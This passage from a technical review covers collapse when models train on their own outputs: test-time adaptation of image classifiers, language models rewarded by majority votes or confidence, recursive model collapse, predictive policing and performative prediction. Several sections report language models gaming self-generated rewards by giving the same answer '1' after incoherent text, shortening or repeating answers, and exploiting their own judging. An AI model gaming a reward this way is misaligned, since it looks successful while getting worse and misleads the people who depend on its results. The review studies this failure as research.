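Σ_0 contains the variance of each feature on source images. γ is 0 when the means match and approaches 1 as they separate. PeTTA averages γ over the classes predicted in the batch. As this average rises, PeTTA strengthens a penalty on distance from the source weights and updates the teacher more slowly.

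If one feature is off by half a standard deviation, PeTTA's signal γ is 0.22. But if 640 features are each off by a tenth of a standard deviation, γ is 0.998, so in a large network γ could reach its maximum long before a collapse. Fog changes the features even if the weights stay fixed, so a high γ may reflect the shift in the data rather than drift in the model. At the maximum, PeTTA's teacher barely updates, which could keep the model stable even if γ were a poor detector.

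The experiments with PeTTA don't establish whether the distance rises before accuracy falls. On repeated ImageNet-C, letting γ control the penalty and the teacher cut the average error from 93.4% to 75.7%. Training towards the source model's predictions without γ cut it to 68.1%, and the full method cut it to 60.5%. Results from other laboratories are less favourable. Hoang and colleagues, who developed PeTTA, measured about 36% accuracy on CCC, but Lim and colleagues got 22.6% on CCC-Medium. Sójka and colleagues got 13.4% on one CCC-Medium stream, below the source model's 16.8%.

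The best-supported early sign of collapse is that predictions concentrate on fewer classes. On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between ETA's accuracy and their measure of how concentrated its predictions were. Both were measured over the same period, so the correlation doesn't show which changed first, but the researchers also tested later resets. On four severe ImageNet-C corruptions repeated 20 times, ETA's accuracy averaged 36.9% when it was reset as soon as concentration passed its running average, 36.3% when concentration had to exceed that average by 0.001, and 28.3% when it had to exceed it by 0.01, which is lower than the 35.9% ETA reached without resets.

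Delay did harm partly because the method stores an average of past parameters and pulls the model towards it after a reset. If the reset comes late, that average includes damaged parameters. About 38% of the resets triggered by alarms lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, almost the same share as with RDumb's fixed schedule (40%). These harmful resets lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 11.6 for RDumb, probably in large part because Lim and colleagues restore only some of the layers. They also found that a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy even though it caused more false alarms, so better accuracy does not prove that the trigger predicted a collapse.

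St-Aubin and Shelhamer used a stricter comparison. They pair a large network with a small one, and score each network's probability matrix P, which has one row per image:

r = ‖P‖_* / √(b · min(b, K))

The numerator is the sum of the matrix's singular values, b is the number of images and K is the number of classes. With 256 images and 1,000 classes, r is 1 if the network confidently puts every image in a different class, 0.06 if it confidently labels every image a truck, and 0.002 if it gives every class the same probability for every image. If a model goes from confidently predicting many classes to confidently predicting only one, r falls, while the entropy of each prediction stays low.

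Their method resets a network when a fast-moving average of r (on a log-odds scale) drops well below a slow-moving one. As a control, they reset each network the same number of times at random moments. On continual ImageNet-C, their method did at least as well as random and scheduled resets in every setting they tested. Matching the number of resets makes this better evidence that the timing matters. However, a night with only trucks would still lower r.

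### Is collapse inevitable?

The results support the claim that collapse depends on the conditions and the method. This is weaker than the claims of Lim and colleagues, who write that any model trained on its own noisy predictions eventually collapses, and Press and colleagues, who write that all the methods of 2023 did so "sooner or later". ROID's error on ImageNet-C changed by less than half a point over 20 visits, and its accuracy with a ResNet-50 stayed well above the source model's at every CCC level. PeTTA remained stable over 40 visits to CIFAR-10-C. Both methods keep using the source model during adaptation, ROID through its weights and PeTTA through its predictions.

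That connection to the source model reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. On CCC-Hard with a vision transformer, ROID averaged 14.3%, slightly below the source model's 14.8%, and its results varied widely between runs. TRIBE also uses the source model, and it failed on ImageNet-C after about ten visits. On CIFAR-10-C, its error had risen by less than three points after 20 visits, and the risk of collapse became clear only when Hoang and colleagues extended the stream to 40 visits.

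## Language models that train on their own answers

Language models can also make their own training targets. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each from a softmax distribution much like an image classifier's. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. The model attempts problems, and training makes the solutions that match an answer key more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced the answer key with a majority vote among the model's own solutions.

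### Training on a majority vote

For each problem, the training program

1. samples several worked solutions from the current model,
2. takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label,
3. gives a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the rest, and
4. updates the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely.

In the update, each solution counts in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward.

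Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but four of the model's eight solutions end in 14, three in 12 and one in 9. The pseudo-label is 14 and the average reward is 0.5, so the solutions ending in 14 have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. If the model had a single score for each answer, the update would change the scores by +0.25 for 14, −0.19 for 12 and −0.06 for 9. The table repeats this update, which is much larger than a real training step, and assumes that the samples always match the model's probabilities.

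| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 14 (wrong) | 50% | 60% | 69% | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| Probability of 12 (correct) | 38% | 29% | 22% | 17% | 11% | 5% |

The average reward equals the first row, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.92 while the model gets worse.

In this example, the push on the majority answer k is p_k(1 − p_k), and the push on any other answer c is −p_k p_c. Each is p_k times the gradient step for a hard pseudo-label. Once all the solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer affects the weights.

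Sampling more solutions doesn't correct the majority vote when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The sampled majority can differ by chance from the model's most likely answer, and the most likely answer can itself be wrong. More samples reduce only the first error. If a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time with three samples and about 98% with 101.

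### Early gains and a later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Each update used 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. They trained separate copies on 12,000 problems from a collection called MATH, 919 from past AIME contests for American school students, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They tested the copies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another contest, AMC. For comparison, they also trained models with the correct answers.

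At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each of the three collections. With MATH and AIME, its peak accuracy matched that of training with correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained with correct answers, and then collapsed, while that model kept improving.

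One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates, so the decline began before the model had trained on most of the problems. Repeated training on the same wrong labels therefore can't explain the decline. The damage must have spread from one input to others, as it does in a stream of images.

The share of solutions that agreed with the vote jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the answer 1. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward whatever the problem is. The equivalent failure in a classifier is labeling every image "truck". The tokens before the answer were close to random, so their entropy was very high, and an alarm triggered by low token entropy would have missed the collapse.

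The model also collapsed on MATH, but only after more than two passes, or 1,500 updates. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues suspected that harder problems make collapse happen sooner, so they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. There was no collapse after three passes through that third, which took about as many updates as one pass through the whole set. Accuracy came close to the level reached by training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Selecting problems by how often the majority answer appeared, which needs no answer key, also worked. But agreement with the vote soon settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and the researchers say longer training could still cause collapse.

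### Labels fixed in advance

Shafayat and colleagues also took a vote among the model's answers to every problem before training began, and used the winning answers as fixed labels throughout training. Training was much more stable than with updated labels, and accuracy was comparable.

A model that answers 1 to everything earns a reward under this scheme only where the stored label is 1. As with a frozen teacher for image models, the model's new mistakes can't change its training targets. The published test is good evidence that the collapse depends on updating the labels. It also suggests that the updates added little accuracy, although it covers only one model.

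### Rewards for confidence

A reward can also come from the model's confidence instead of a vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared four such rewards with majority voting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
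| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of those distributions | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer, so short answers score higher. Averaging removes this advantage, but a repeated phrase is easy to predict, so repetition raises an answer's average.

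Early in training, majority voting matched or exceeded training with correct answers. Performance eventually declined in nearly all the settings the researchers tried for the five rewards. With the most stable settings for majority voting, the collapse came after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. The researchers conclude that the settings determine when a model collapses, not whether it does. One exception is self-certainty, which stayed stable whatever the number of sampled solutions but brought little improvement. Some image models likewise stay stable at a very low learning rate because they barely learn.

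With majority voting, the model collapsed sooner when it sampled more solutions per problem. It collapsed within 180 updates with 32 solutions and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. A penalty on distance from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 updates.

Larger models didn't last longer. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. Two pairs of small models can't show whether this holds for much larger ones. Earlier training also mattered. The original Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40, while a version trained on example responses improved before it collapsed.

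Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He et al. therefore propose the time to collapse as a test of a model's potential that takes little compute, and say it doesn't require correct answers. But they define collapse as the point where "reward accuracy" falls below 1%, and calculating reward accuracy requires comparing the rewards with the correct answers.

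### How wrong votes can still help

He et al. used a confidence reward to train a model on each of 25 problems in isolation, as in the worked example. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's top answer was correct.

Training on many problems at once can make a model more accurate than its original majority vote. *TTRL* (2025) applies majority-vote training to the test problems themselves, using 64 solutions for each vote and 32 for the update. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-solution vote on the MATH-500 problem set from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even single solutions were more accurate on average than the original vote. Training could not have achieved this by only moving the model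 towards its initial majority answer on each problem, so training on some problems must have improved its answers to others.

Wilson and colleagues measured this effect in the gradients. In a typical batch, more than 99% of the change in the model's output for a problem came from the gradients of other problems. In one batch of 256 problems, there were 76 where the majority answer was wrong but some solutions were correct. According to a first-order estimate, the combined update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of those 76.

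Wrong labels therefore do little harm if their errors point in different directions. If each reward has an independent chance ε of being flipped, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) G

where G is the update from the correct rewards. With 30% of rewards flipped, the update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its size. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same fraction by a shared rule, based on the length of the solutions, the direction was lost. This is the same distinction as the one between scattered and systematic mistakes in image classifiers.

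On five models, the errors from majority votes were about as scattered as those from random rewards. But the researchers measured them at the start of training and at a few later checkpoints, not during a collapse. Training with correct answers still ended ahead, so small differences also added up.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates, none of its votes on those problems was correct, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. Such gains may come partly from learning to present answers in the expected format. Ding notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) that even random rewards can improve some models. A gain on one model is therefore weak evidence that the votes taught it any mathematics, and *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) recommends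 checking such gains across models.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, keeping the batch size at 32 and the number of updates at 600. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repeated runs, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Their model soon gave the same answer to a given problem every time, so it had little left to learn from.

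Ding explains this with a model in which every problem has two possible answers. The log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all the problems, and λ measures how strongly v affects each one. In a real model, v might represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With three samples per problem, the average push on z is

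F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of the first answer. If half the problems favour each answer, the pushes on v cancel. But a small accidental change in v grows as long as F rises with z, which it does while the favoured answer has a probability below 79%. The earlier illustration with trucks, cars and a shared offset has the same instability.

The number of problems, N, matters because each problem receives only 1/N of the training, while v receives a push from all of it. With more problems, each one stays uncertain for longer, but the shared change grows as fast as before. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at about

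λ² N ln(F_max / F(a)) = 2.6

where a is the initial size of the log-odds and F_max = 0.096 is the largest possible push. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the critical number is about 500 problems if the favoured answers start at a probability of 62%, and about 4,500 if they start at 73%. Starting above 79% prevents this kind of collapse in the model, which may be why the easy third of DAPO was safer.

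Ding then tested the idea in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is stronger evidence than a matching curve, but the theory predicted individual runs no more accurately than a rule that always predicts collapse. A bonus for varied answers across the batch, similar to the diversity terms for image classifiers, stabilised the original shared direction, but another direction then became unstable and accuracy still fell.

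Ding's account is compatible with the scattered errors that Wilson and colleagues measured, since a shared error can start too small to notice. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when a model revisits the same problems until errors accumulate. The run on 32 mostly mislabelled problems is evidence against that, because the model revisited each problem about 600 times without collapsing.

### Text models that adapt to a stream

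Mathematics training differs from test-time adaptation in several ways, most obviously in its repeated passes over a chosen set of problems. *CTTA-T* (December 2025) provides the closest text counterpart to an adapting image classifier. It tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage, on streams of 7 or 11 tasks. Some tasks had typing, speech-recognition or translation errors, others were in Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, and others used different kinds of passages. The model received no correct answers and adapted after each batch of 16 examples.

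| Exactly correct answers (%) | Average of six streams | 11 tasks, first order | 11 tasks, second order | 11 tasks, third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 54.2 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| Tent | 26.8 | 36.0 | 19.7 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA | 39.1 | 47.7 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| SAR | 52.1 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.4 |
| CTTA-T | 55.9 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 57.7 |

The last three columns contain the same tasks in different orders, so only the order can explain why Tent's score ranges from 36.0% to 8.3%. A model that kept nothing from earlier batches would have the same average in any order. The researchers report that Tent failed first and that its outputs became biased towards certain classes, as happens in image models. They used one learning rate for all the methods, so better tuning might have reduced the failures.

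The paper's own method is a teacher and student with three additions, tested one at a time. The plain teacher and student scored 40.7%. Adjusting the teacher's update speed to the size of the shift raised this to 45.3%, and correcting and filtering its predictions raised it to 47.6%. Only the last addition, randomly restoring some of the teacher's weights to their source values, lifted the score above the source model's, to 55.9%, a net gain of less than two points. In text as in images, keeping a connection to the source model seems to account for much of the stability.

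A more robustly trained source model started at 58.5% and lost less when updated, falling to 43.0% with Tent and 53.9% with CoTTA. In a separate test, BERT classified the sentiment of product and service reviews. CoTTA matched the source model on the first task but was 9.5 points behind it on Japanese and 6.8 behind on Russian, the last two tasks.

### Generated answers and checkable tasks

Wrong batch statistics have no counterpart in these text models, which normalize each token's features separately. Their collapses must come from the training itself.

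Loss of diversity is also a warning sign in language models, and it is easier to interpret in mathematics than in driving, because hundreds of unrelated problems are very unlikely to share the answer 1. Within a single problem, however, agreement among the solutions rises both when the model learns and when it becomes confidently wrong. Agreement can also be undesirable when a task has several correct solutions, so *MS-TTRL* (2026) tries to keep the answers varied for such tasks.

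Because a language model generates its answers, it also has more ways to score better in training without becoming more accurate. An image classifier can only shift probability among its classes, but a language model can shorten its answers, repeat itself or write nonsense before a standard answer.

Some generated answers are easy to check. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution takes search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. They had a model judge its own solutions and used its verdicts as rewards. Around update 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judging. They then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. Accuracy ended higher than with an entropy reward.

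The model still has to be a competent judge. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two sets of judging instructions, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. For Countdown, a short program could judge the answers in place of the model without error, but no such program exists for deciding whether a shape in the fog is a truck.

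## Systems retrained on data shaped by their own outputs

Tent, CoTTA and majority-vote training all use a model's own answers as targets in its loss. A model's outputs can also reach later training through the dataset. For example, people publish text that a language model wrote, and a developer collects it to train the next model. Similarly, a police department patrols where a program predicts crime, and the patrols affect which crimes officers record.

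### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose a program fits a bell curve to n real measurements, draws n new values from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and fits again. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too small on average, and each generation inherits the shortfall:

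E[σ̂²_k] = (1 − 1/n)^k σ²

With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 37% of the original.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. A few runs with very large variances keep the average at its original value while the variance of a typical run shrinks. The table gives approximate values for n = 100, with medians calculated from the distribution of the random factor.

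| Variance remaining after | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, average | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Maximum likelihood, median | 82% | 13% | practically 0 |
| Unbiased estimate, average | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unbiased estimate, median | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |

Doubling n roughly doubles the number of generations needed for the same loss.

Words disappear in a similar way if each generation estimates word probabilities only by counting the words in its predecessor's output. A word missing from one sample gets a probability of zero and can never return. Under Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs once in a large original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations and a 2% chance of surviving 100. A word that occurs 100 times has about an 86% chance of surviving 100 generations.

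Unlike in the Gaussian mixture model of Hoang and colleagues, nobody flips any labels here. Finite samples are enough to cause the loss.

### The 2024 experiment with language models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made this problem widely known as "model collapse". The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary little. It attributes collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training that doesn't find the best fit.

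Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. This reduced its perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, from 115 to 34. They then used the model to generate continuations for every 64-token block of the original text, and trained the next generation on those continuations. In one setting, later generations trained on no original text. In another, each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

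Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that when models were trained without the original training text, perplexity rose at first, then fell back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced.

The experiment used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This probably removed some rare wording at every generation, much as sharpening a pseudo-label lowers the probability of the less likely classes. But the prompts came from real text, so the loop was not completely closed even in the first setting.

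Shumailov and colleagues also proved that, with unbiased estimates, the expected squared distance between the fitted bell curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from drift in the mean, not from the lost variance. A short calculation shows that the mean's expected squared error grows by σ²/n per generation with unbiased estimates, but never exceeds σ² with maximum likelihood, because the mean moves less each generation as the variance shrinks.

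### Replacing data or accumulating it

The bell-curve example discards all earlier data at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) argued that data on the internet accumulate instead, and compared the two cases in linear regression. Each generation fits d coefficients to T examples, with T greater than d + 1, then produces new labels by adding fresh noise of variance σ² to its predictions. The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). The table shows how many times larger the error becomes.

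| Generation | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest outputs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | unlimited |
| Only the newest outputs, but i times as many in generation i | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 | unlimited |
| All data so far | 1 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

When data accumulate, the labels from generation i make up 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum of these terms approaches π²/6. The middle row, which is approximate, shows that a larger dataset slows the growth in error but stops it only if the earlier data remain. In Wu and colleagues' regression model, by contrast, repeated fitting loses signal because there are fewer examples than features.

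Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The error rose faster when the models generated text at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1. In variational autoencoders, a type of image model, accumulation only slowed the decline, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

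*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks to zero. But it compares a mixture of real and synthetic examples with an equally large set of real ones. By that standard, the last row of the table also shows harm, since the error ends 64% above its starting point.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error and the loss of rare data. They describe a graph in which an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse, while another cited the graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

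Schaeffer and colleagues expect that error in commercial language models won't grow without limit, but that some rare data will disappear. They base this forecast on industry practice. Developers keep their real data after training each model, and their datasets have grown. Meta, for example, trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The experiments above ran the loop deliberately in the laboratory, and none measured a series of commercial models trained on one another's published text.

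### How much real data is enough

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, analysed a loop in which every generation trains on a fixed share a of original data and a share 1 − a of the newest outputs. If each generation adds a similar distortion, their limit on the accumulated distortion after i generations is proportional to

(1 − (1 − a)^i) / a

As a, the share of real data, approaches zero, this approaches i, so the limit grows with every generation. With 10% real data it never exceeds 10, and with 1% it never exceeds 100. Any constant share of real data keeps the limit finite, but a small share may leave it too high to be useful.

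Fu and colleagues also say that a constant share of real data is enough for transformers that learn from examples in their prompt, but the share given by their formula can be very high. For six layers, it is 90% when the bound on the size of the attention weights is 0.1, and more than 99.999% when the bound is 1. These shares are sufficient under the proof's assumptions, and a smaller share might also work.

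Larger samples can substitute for some real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the fitted parameters as a random walk and studies how fast the sample must grow to keep them near their true values. The sample must grow faster when the estimates are biased.

The newest result, from *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026), doesn't require anyone to separate real data from generated data. Turgeman and Tirer studied a bell curve fitted to all the data collected so far, where the current model generates a fraction g of each new batch and the rest is real. They proved that the estimates converge to the truth for any constant g below 1. The estimates still converge if the real share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

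Convergence can be extremely slow, though. The generated samples match the model's current mean on average, so only the real ones move it towards the true mean. With N samples in the pool, one more sample removes on average a fraction (1 − g)/N of the remaining error. The squared error therefore falls roughly as N^(−2(1−g)) when g is above one half. When g is below one half, sampling noise dominates and the squared error falls as 1/N, as it would with only real data. At g = 0.9, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at g = 0.99 it takes about 10^15 times as much.

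Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10. Later generations of the model were better than the first whenever the new batches included any real images, but never when all the images were generated. When generated images made up a large share of the batches, though, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

A model can perform well on average while losing rare cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare category falls below a chosen level. In that study, each model trains on fixed amounts of fresh real data and of outputs from the model immediately before it, so a category can recover after a bad generation.

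### When patrols decide which crimes go on record

A system's outputs can also shape its training data by influencing what people observe. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police precinct as an urn in which red balls represent recorded crimes in district A and black balls represent those in district B. Each day the precinct draws a ball, sends its one officer to the corresponding district and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, the precinct adds another ball of the same colour.

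If both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely. The precinct never learns that the rates are equal, because chance in the early days affects where it sends patrols later.

In an urn model of patrol allocation, if an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%. The small difference grows because crime rates affect both where the model sends patrols and what those patrols find.

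However, with rates this similar, the result would take an extremely long time to appear. Ignoring chance, the count for B grows as the 1.1th power of the count for A. If the counts start equal, A's count has to grow about 1,000-fold before B receives two thirds of the patrols, and about 3.5-billion-fold before B receives 90%. Over any realistic period, old records and early luck would matter more than a difference of one percentage point.

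The drift was much faster in a simulation with larger differences between districts and a limited memory. Ensign and colleagues based it on past incident counts from two districts of Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use there. They limited the urn's memory by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per day. Patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the busier district, but within 1,000 simulated days the model was allocating practically all of them there.

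Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem, because the reports don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both follow the true rates, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, B would get 53.6% instead of the correct 52.4%. A modest outside signal removes most of the runaway effect, but in practice reporting varies between districts and types of crime.

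The researchers' correction discards a larger share of discovered crimes in districts that get more patrols. If district A receives 90% of patrols and district B 10%, the precinct keeps 10% of the crimes its officers discover in A and 90% of those in B. With equal crime rates, both districts then add the same number of records on average. The correction also kept PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, near the right shares in simulations. The simulations used real historical records but generated all later crimes artificially, so they show that the program is vulnerable to this feedback but don't show how any city's patrols changed.

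A recommender system could enter a similar loop. If it learns only from clicks, a film it never shows gets no clicks, however much viewers would have liked it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, add that recommendations shape people's preferences and so what they consume, but they mention this only as an example and do not measure it. The urn results don't establish the size of the effect in a working recommender.

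### When predictions change the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the data that appear when the bank uses a model with parameters θ. Each retraining then finds the best model for the data that the previous one produced:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

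where ℓ is the loss. The process settles if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data change when the parameters change, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this ratio is below 1. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

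Their biased-coin example can be recast as lending. Suppose half the applicants are in a high-risk group, and the model predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for them and 0.5 − θ for the others. The actual probabilities are 0.5 ± (0.2 + 0.25θ), so a larger predicted gap between the groups widens the actual gap. Retraining with squared error gives θ_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.25θ_t.

| High-risk group | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
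|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 50% | 70% | 75% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Actual default rate under that model | 70% | 75% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 76.7% |

At the limit, the predictions match the outcomes exactly, so a calibration check would show no error. Yet 76.7% of the group default, compared with 70% if the model did not distinguish between the groups.

The model with θ = 0.4, not the stable model, has the lowest possible squared error. It predicts a 90% default rate and produces one of 80%. Its predictions are too extreme, but they make the outcomes easier to predict. Low error and good consequences for borrowers are therefore different goals.

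Abrupt decisions can prevent retraining from converging. In another example from the paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

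Keeping old data can help here too. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining with data from earlier rounds settles in a broader class of problems. In the alternating example, a model that predicts the average of all past outcomes approaches 0.5, the prediction with the lowest error.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they programmed how applicants would change their applications in response to the model. Their evidence about the feedback is therefore simulated, like that of Ensign and colleagues.

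### Comparison with self-updating classifiers

| System | What supplies the training target | Outside signal | What makes the error grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating classifier | Its own predictions | New images, and the source model if the method keeps it | Wrong labels shared by similar images |
| Series of generative models | Samples from earlier models | Real data in the mixture | Sampling and fitting errors, especially after old data disappear |
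| Patrol model | Crimes that officers discover | Residents' reports | More records from places that already get more patrols |
| Loan model | Actual repayments and defaults | The outcomes themselves, although the model affects them | Outcomes that respond strongly to predictions |

In the patrol and loan models, every record can be correct. The crimes that officers discover did happen, and the borrowers recorded as defaulting did default. Checking the labels would expose a classifier's mistakes, but here it would not reveal that the system's own outputs influenced which records were collected.

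This difference also affects which remedies work. The patrol correction resembles DSBR, which gives less weight to classes that a classifier predicts often. But the precinct knows how much its own choices inflated the records because it knows how often it patrolled each district, while a classifier has no comparable measure of its own bias.

The effect of freezing part of a system also varies. Keeping the original dataset protects generative models much as a frozen teacher protects an image classifier. But if the bank stopped retraining after the first round, its model would keep predicting a 70% default rate for the high-risk group while 75% defaulted. Retraining makes the bank's predictions accurate, but the bank could lower the default rate only by changing how it acts on them.
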